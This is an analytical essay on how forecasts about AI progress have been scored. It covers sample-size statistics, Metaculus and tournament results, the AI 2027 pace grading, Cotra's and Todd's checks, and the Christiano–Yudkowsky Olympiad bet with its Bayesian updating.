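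The share of n independent events that happen has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the better forecaster to win 95% of the time, the gap of 5 percentage points between the true probability and the 75% cutoff must be at least 1.645 standard deviations. The harder case is p = 70%:

n = 1.645² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 227

So it takes about 230 independent questions. The number is similar for two people who answer only yes or no, one right 70% of the time and the other 80%. If they answer separate lists, each needs about 290 questions for an 80% chance that the difference will be statistically significant. If they answer the same list and make nearly the same mistakes, fewer than 100 might be enough.

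Most gaps in skill are smaller than this. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated a forecaster who knows every true probability and a rival whose forecasts are off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The rival still won about 24% of 50-question tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test for AI forecasters, would need between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to reliably detect a slight advantage over market prices. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) had 202 questions, and the smallest difference in logarithmic score that its experiments could reliably detect ranged from 0.023 to 0.061. If 80% is right, the 80% forecaster's expected lead over the 70% forecaster is only about 0.026.

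All these numbers assume independent questions, which forecasts about AI rarely are. If r is the correlation between any two questions on a list of n, the list is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. With a correlation of only 0.1, 230 questions are worth fewer than ten, and no number of extra questions can raise the total above ten. A forecaster has to find unrelated groups of questions instead. If questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups, each group is worth 1.8 independent questions. Matching 230 independent questions then takes about 1,270 questions in 127 groups, and it is hard to think of 127 unrelated things about AI.

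Nobody knows the real correlation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor explained 79.4% of the variation in leading models' scores across a set of benchmarks. In tests of AI agents, *Messier* (2026) found that the largest factor explained only 25% to 33.5% of the variation in how models ranked. This evidence is indirect, because forecasters need to know whether progress will surprise them on many tests at once, and both papers measured whether the same models do well across tests.

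Metaculus handles correlation by giving related questions less weight. Each question in a group of N logically related questions gets a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1), so three questions count as 1.5 and 64 count as about six. One AI system fell from 18th to 36th when Metaculus applied its weights, even though it had answered more than 100 questions. The formula is a rule of thumb, and Metaculus admits that people can reasonably disagree about the weights. Spreading questions over several years would also help, so that one surprising year does not decide most of them.

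### Grading forecasts that have no probability

Many published forecasts come without a probability, so none of these formulas applies to them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later as hits, partials or misses. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 and has since graded, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a 48% hit rate, or 57% with half credit for partials.

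Publications rarely check their own predictions in public, and it is useful when they do, but we can't tell from this one's hit rate whether its forecasters were well calibrated. If "we predict" meant 80% and partly correct predictions count as failures, their average Brier score was 0.35, worse than saying 50% every time. If it meant 20%, they were far too cautious.

The hit rate isn't much evidence of skill either, because it also depends on how hard the predictions were. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its calls were for unlikely events. Some were, but its scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also lists hits for predicting that Nvidia's challengers would not meaningfully weaken its position, that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, and that global AI governance would make limited progress.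 The report's 33 hits would be impressive if well-informed outsiders had given the 69 events an average probability of 30%, because they would have expected about 21. If the average had been 50%, 33 hits would be about what they expected.

The forecasters also grade themselves, and a few of the hits are generous. They predicted that small hybrid models would match the best accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition test, and counted a hit when one "almost matched" it (89.53% against 90.88%). They counted another for models that made "progress in this direction", although they had predicted that such models would surpass human performance in large and rich games. The third was a prediction that a large AI company would acquire or build an inference-focused AI chip company. According to the scorecard, the 2024 report had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the forecasters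 promise elsewhere in the report never to edit the original wording. Counting these three as misses would lower the hit rate to 43%.

A grade of "partial" can mean that a forecast got the trend right but its size wrong. The report also gave a partial to a forecast that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026, although this was still unresolved because the November elections had not taken place. If the forecaster had given a probability, it would have been scored after the votes were counted, with no need for a partial grade.

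The breakdown by topic is even less reliable. The report lists geopolitics and investment as weak areas, at 38% each with half credit, but each figure comes from four forecasts. Changing one miss to a hit would raise that topic's figure to 63%.

Timing explains several of the misses. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. A probability distribution over dates would have earned some credit for being only a few years early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* instead compares the pace of events with the forecast. It found that growth in computing power was mostly on pace and that AI's boost to software research was behind. This method shows whether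 events are running ahead of or behind the forecast, but not how confident the forecasters were. Its results can also change when estimates are revised. The research boost fell behind mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large the boost already was in early 2025.

Adding probabilities to old forecasts doesn't work well, because everyone now knows what happened. Open forecasts are easier to fix because the forecasters can still attach a probability to each one. Outsiders can independently do the same, which gives a baseline to beat. The State of AI Report already invites readers to vote on its nine open forecasts for the year to 2027. One of them reads only "AGI 2027", so it also needs clearer terms before it can be scored.

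## How forecasts about AI have scored

Several groups have scored large sets of forecasts about AI. Most of the forecasters underestimated progress, especially in mathematics and in AI companies' revenue. They did not underestimate everything, though, and some of the results are much stronger evidence than others.

### Benchmark scores that outran the forecasts

In August 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June 2022 and on the same date in the next three years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results:

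| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The first two results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he was fairly sure he would have missed on MATH anyway. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on width. AI's actual 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

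The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too high. But forecasters should have allowed for a jump like this. One reader pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

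Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, whose prediction of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 had struck him as surprisingly high. He published his own forecasts for the second year, and his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both fairly close to his median. Metaculus did slightly better than he did, and the Hypermind forecasters again gave almost no probability to the actual MMLU score. But GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of it set the MATH record, so the two results were hardly independent tests.

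In a 2023 post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reviewed surveys of AI researchers. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, but language and programming skills arrived earlier than they expected, and game playing and robotics arrived later. Researchers surveyed in mid-2022 did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

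### Were Metaculus's AI forecasts near chance?

In 2023 a critic calculated that the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions and called this "near chance", because someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that the critic had used only a small subset of its questions, and scored all the resolved ones it had filed under AI, 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 about quantities or dates. Lower is better in both columns:

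| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Quantities and dates (continuous ranked probability score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast gives more influence to people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes. This helped on yes-or-no questions but hurt slightly on numerical ones, where the community was already overconfident on the questions it got most wrong.

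Metaculus also simulated how a perfectly calibrated community would have scored on the 64 questions. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, it scored worse than 0.207 through bad luck. So the real community might have been perfectly calibrated, but 64 questions are too few to show that it was.

Metaculus shows that its AI forecasts did better than chance, but the baselines are easy to beat. For quantities, the baseline spreads its probability evenly over the range the question allows, so a very wide range makes every forecaster look good. Forecasts that extended recent trends would have been a tougher comparison. The questions ranged from export bans to the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus warns that a good record across all of them does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

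A Brier score doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little. The forecaster Charles Dillon had earlier examined Metaculus's AI questions and found weak evidence that the community expected more progress than occurred, whereas forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected less.

### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the extinction probabilities discussed earlier, also asked about the near future. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. The scoring is in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The institute also published a summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which lists the probabilities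 that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, but the experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. The experts had no such advantage across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. On the full set, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group.

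The participants did not underestimate technology in general. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

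The institute had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve the most trust, but it found no answer. People who feared extinction were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as people who did not. The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result means that forecasters' track records don't yet settle the argument between superforecasters and AI experts about extinction. Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, because 38 questions on mixed subjects measure skill only roughly, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The questions that resolve in 2030 should help a little to settle the argument. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

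### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results in early 2026 with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was much more bullish than the public or most superforecasters.

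| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
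| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The overall FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it combined predictions made before and after a major announcement. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI said its o3 model had scored about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median after it was around 10% too high.

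Forecasts for Cybench were 20 percentage points too low. Judging from the few dozen forecasters who explained their answers, some ignored the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because they might suggest that the companies' models were good at cyberattacks.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the forecasts clearly overestimated progress. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to about 80%, because other analyses had found faults in only 5 to 10% of problems. OpenAI's later audit, described earlier, found serious flaws in about 16% of the benchmark, so faulty problems may explain more of the overestimate than Epoch AI thought.

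The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

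Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, and the true one was nearer $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third overall, also forecast too little revenue. In January 2026 she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish on benchmarks but had "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of about $17 billion.

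Respondents could also add 80% intervals. The share of intervals that contained the answer ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged about 77% over the seven questions. These intervals were far better than those in Carlini's survey. However, fewer than half the respondents gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been the better forecasters.

People who expected machines to surpass all workers by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to show which group was right about the longer term. Epoch AI notes that some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and these people can forecast benchmark scores as well as anyone.

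### How fast is the world moving compared with *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, contained many numerical predictions, which the AI Futures Project has graded by pace. If something was predicted to take six months and took eight, progress ran at 6/8, or 75%, of the predicted pace. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65% and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A note added in July revised the figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which predictions to include and how to average them.

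The February figure came from grouping the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors thought this was a worse measure, but the choice of averaging method alone could account for much of the apparent improvement since February.

Individual predictions varied even more:

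- *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had valuations reaching that level in June.
- METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, by how long they take a person. This "time horizon" grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

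A grade of 66% seems fairer for the time horizon, because readers in April 2025 could see only the published graph. But the authors may have graded themselves too harshly on AI's boost to software research, which fell behind mainly because of the lowered starting estimate mentioned earlier. One of them later commented on the AI Futures Project (2026) blog that AI's contribution had grown significantly during 2025 and that the grade was arguably unfair.

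Combining predictions into one grade can also hide how each one turned out. An outside writer cited a grade of 80% for the companies' revenue. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts explained that the grade averaged revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and valuation, which had been running at 44% of the predicted pace. Valuation had since roughly caught up.

The August regrading dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. That probably raised the result, because SWE-bench had been one of the weaker predictions. The largest remaining error was about public concern, which had not risen in the survey the authors used to measure it. They wondered whether the survey was a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader replied that their impression came mostly from people who already care about AI, and trusted the survey more.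 Another suggestion was to leave public concern out of the calculation, because it doesn't make AI develop faster. *AI 2027* had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and as far as the authors knew, it had not.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication (the original figures divided by 0.65), or between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the future, and adjusting for that moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

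### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra chose a pair of tasks in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the harder one. On 13 August she checked how they stood, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Her verdicts appeared on Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Area | Task at about 80% | Verdict | Task at about 20% | Verdict |
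|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
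| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If an unfinished task has the same chance of being completed each month, an 80% chance over the whole year implies about a 62% chance by mid-August, and a 20% chance implies about 13%. On that assumption, she should have expected AI to complete about three of the easier tasks and between zero and one of the harder ones by that date. On a generous count, it had completed three and one. Her assessment is more convincing for mathematics, where AI had found more than a dozen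 machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for open questions in a couple of months, and for software, where her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate already looked too low by early March.

The verdicts also depended on the judge. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised a child's party somewhere without anyone reporting it, while Sol did not count the task as done. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer and marked the task unclear. Fable also counted the four-minute film as done at first, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

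### Todd's comparison of the forecasters

The widest comparison so far is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd checks his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of results. Many of the forecasts came from a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

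| Forecast | Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
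| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. By his count, three of his own five formal forecasts had outcomes inside his intervals, and the other two were much too slow. He found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, and suggested that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for whatever the leaders promised in six would have done well. "Slightly" understates the error at the upper end of that range, because something that takes 18 months instead of six has happened at a third of the predicted pace, far below the 65% that made *AI 2027* look too fast.

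The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

He attributes his errors to two mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, but he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains on benchmarks. When scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so models can go from failing a benchmark to nearly solving it in a few steps. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both.

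Todd compared numbers with results and did not calculate a proper score. His timing also favours the conclusion that people underestimated the pace of progress, because by October a forecast for the end of December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd acknowledges that his own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Cotra's August check has the same timing problem, because AI could already have completed a task by then but could not yet have missed the deadline. Checking later would not change the result for FrontierMath, where the forecast was 32% and AI had already reached 94% with three months to go.

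### Too slow and too fast at once

Todd's conclusion is compatible with the grading of *AI 2027*, because Todd compares progress with what most forecasters expected, while the grading compares it with the scenario's timeline. Suppose most forecasters expect a milestone in four years, a scenario puts it one year away, and it happens after 18 months. Progress was then much faster than the forecasters expected, but only 67% as fast as in the scenario. Something like this happened with METR's 80% time horizon. It passed the level most forecasters expected for the end of 2026 about eight months early, even though it had been growing at only 66% of the pace in *AI 2027*'s published graph.

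The scenario also followed its authors' most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians. They should therefore have expected events to run somewhat behind it, so a pace of 75% doesn't show that their full distribution was too early.

*AI 2027* was too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But both the scenario and the 2025 survey were too fast on SWE-bench Verified. A single verdict such as "too slow" averages over these differences and can change with the mix of questions. Forecasters look much too slow if most of the questions are about mathematics and revenue, but better, or even too fast, if the questions are about robots, public concern or resistance to doctored images. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

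The choice of forecasters matters just as much. The median respondent to the 2025 survey expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and was almost exactly right. Eight months later, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of his panel.

Looking only at famous predictions can lead to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public claims about AI. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five claims are far too few to judge anyone by, and bold claims attract attention partly because they are unlikely.

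Graders can also disagree about the same events. The ledger lists the prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as a miss. The AI Futures Project rated its own prediction for that year, that AI would function more like employees, as fairly accurate. The two claims are worded slightly differently, but neither specifies how much work an agent must do to count as an employee. The AI Futures Project, Metaculus, Cotra and Todd also all graded their own work. They were frank about their mistakes, but a grade is easier to trust when the question came with a number and someone else looked up the answer.

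## Changing your mind after a surprising result

A score shows how far off a forecast was, but not how much the forecaster should change their mind. People struggle to judge that fairly once they know the result, because they can usually find an argument for a large change or for none. Paul Christiano dealt with this in February 2022 by writing down beforehand how he would react if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

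### The Olympiad prediction

The Olympiad is the leading contest for high-school mathematicians. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems, and roughly the top 8% win gold.

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event to which their views of AI gave different probabilities, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of being able to win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano, who had been at the 2008 Olympiad, at first thought this was out of reach. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he gave AI an 8% chance of gold and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. He later wrote on Manifold that people tend to overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are, and that wanting to be consistent had helped keep his estimate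 low.

Yudkowsky and Christiano used different deadlines. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before that July's contest. An AI built in October that solved the July problems might have counted under Yudkowsky's deadline but not Christiano's. Christiano would have given about 10% to that looser version. Before the 2025 contest, he published detailed terms for conceding. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one.

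In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* doubted that OpenAI's announcement met the terms yet, but Manifold's market jumped to 93% and later resolved yes, which Christiano confirmed. Because the golds came in July, the outcome was the same under either deadline.

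Christiano's 4% forecast did better, though only because he had worded it carefully. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which is normally the hardest. But Christiano's forecast counted problem 3 as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3. In 2025 no AI solved problem 6. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano earned no credit against him for being right.

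### How much credit the winner earned

Christiano measured the result in bits:

credit = log₂(winner's probability / loser's probability)

Both probabilities are for what actually happened, so the credit is the gap between the two men's logarithmic scores, using base 2.

| Result | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano |

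The amounts are unequal because both men thought a gold was unlikely. Going by his own 16%, Yudkowsky expected to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. Christiano expected to gain about 0.04. Either man would have needed at least 20 similar bets to expect to be one bit ahead. Christiano wished they had found more bets.

Yudkowsky might have scored higher with a more precise forecast. He had said "at least" 16%, and Christiano urged him to name a higher number in advance if he believed one. With a forecast of 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits for a gold and lost 0.44 bits otherwise. Christiano eventually treated his forecast of "at least" 16% as exactly 16%.

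At first Christiano wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky after a failure. Their money would end up in the same ratios if each started with $1,000 and staked the Kelly amount. At a price of 12%, Yudkowsky would stake $45 and Christiano $333. After a gold they would have $1,333 and $667, a ratio of 2 to 1.

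A reader thought this was far too strong and suggested factors of 1.05 for a gold and 1.005 for a failure, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, but readers want to know whose general model of AI is better, and they have other evidence about that. He moved the doubling rule to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

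A short calculation shows what the reader's 1.05 assumes. Let w be the chance that the two forecasts followed from the men's general models of AI, so that a gold had a 16% chance if Yudkowsky's model was right and 8% if Christiano's was. Otherwise the forecasts were just guesses, and a gold had a 12% chance whoever was right. Yudkowsky's weight should then grow by a factor of

(12 + 4w) / (12 − 4w)

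which is 2 when w is 100%, 1.4 when it is 50%, and 1.05 when it is about 7%. A low value seems right here. Christiano had said beforehand that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. One commenter also thought that most people in deep learning would have gone even higher than 16%, in which case the bit says more about Christiano's mistake than about any special insight of Yudkowsky's.

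### Saying beforehand what would change your mind

Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff (a very sudden jump in what AI can do) from 30% to about 50%.

We can calculate from these numbers how strong he thought the evidence would be. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so by Bayes' rule the likelihood ratio is 2. He was treating a gold as having a 12.8% chance if transformative AI arrives by 2040, and half that, 6.4%, if it doesn't. For a hard takeoff, the ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3.

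They also determine how he should have reacted to a failure. A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the result, weighted by how likely each result is. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence in the other. For transformative AI by 2040, with x as the probability after a failure:

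0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

so x is about 23.7%. In the same way, his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen to about 28.3%.

A fall of 1.3 percentage points is easy to overlook, especially when it comes in stages. If the 8% was spread evenly over the four contests, the first one without a gold should have lowered the 25% by only about 0.3 points. But a forecaster who raises their probability after every breakthrough and ignores every quiet year will end up much too confident that AI is coming soon. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) avoids this mistake. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was plausible, and treated the lack of it as evidence that AI research would not be fully automated before 2028.

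The gold did not justify the full rise to 40% either. Christiano had said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

### Surprising results and informative ones

A result is surprising if the forecaster gave it a low probability. It is informative about a hypothesis if it was much more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. For example, an AI could unexpectedly win gold because the problems happened to suit it, and this would be little evidence about when AI will transform the world.

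Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes roughly this argument about the July golds. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team:

| Problem | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|
| The five that AI solved at the 2025 Olympiad | 5 to 25 |
| One that Google's Deep Think had solved from a US contest, announced in May 2025 | 30 |
| The hardest that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 Olympiad | 40 |
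| The one that AI failed to solve at the 2025 Olympiad | 50 |

The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether AI had improved on problems in that range. Only extremely rapid progress would have let a model solve the last problem. Epoch AI did find one real advance, in reliability. Both models could submit only one answer per problem, and each wrote five proofs in ordinary language without a logical gap, although no program can check such proofs.

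Explanations offered after a result deserve some suspicion, but Epoch AI had warned before the contest that medals were a "fickle metric" and that people would need to look at the individual problems. It had also given only a 5% chance to a language model finding a creative solution or solving problem 3 or 6. The models then solved problem 3, which is usually hard but was rated only 25 for difficulty that year, so the forecast's proxy for difficulty failed. This is a fair reason not to change one's view of AI's creativity very much, but the forecast should still get a bad score for giving a 5% chance to something that happened.

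How informative a result is also depends on what people already know. By the time of the contest, AlphaProof had reached silver-medal level, and Manifold's market had stood at 45% at one point before the results. If a gold still implied 40% for transformative AI by 2040 and a failure 23.7%, then someone who gave gold a 45% chance should already have been at

0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 23.7% = 31%

More than a third of the rise would have come before the contest. Someone who stayed at 25% until July and then jumped to 40% would have ignored years of evidence.

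### Predictable updating

If a forecaster expects future evidence to persuade them, they should already be partly persuaded. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, but is 90% sure that the next generation of models will alarm them enough to raise their estimate to 40%. If it doesn't, they will lower their estimate to 10%. Their probability today should be 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%, or 37%.

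The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how people get into this position in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. They may accept in the abstract that AI will become far more capable, but feel little about it until they use such a system and it seems real. Carlsmith thinks a person who reasons well should expect, on average, to be as scared when they use a future model as they are now. He has come to trust his own gut feeling less, which was comparatively sceptical of doom.

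He also corrects a common misreading of the rule. The direction of a change can be predictable as long as the average change is zero. In 2022 Christiano could be 92% sure that the Olympiad would slightly lower his probability of transformative AI by 2040, since there was an 8% chance of a much larger rise.

Yudkowsky had this kind of error in mind when he mocked the Metaculus forecasters in 2022 and said that a sane person's beliefs should follow a random walk. Zack Davis, commenting on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, understood him to mean that Yudkowsky had accepted the power of deep learning after the Go program AlphaGo won in 2016, while the Metaculus forecasters did so only after seeing systems such as Gato in 2022.

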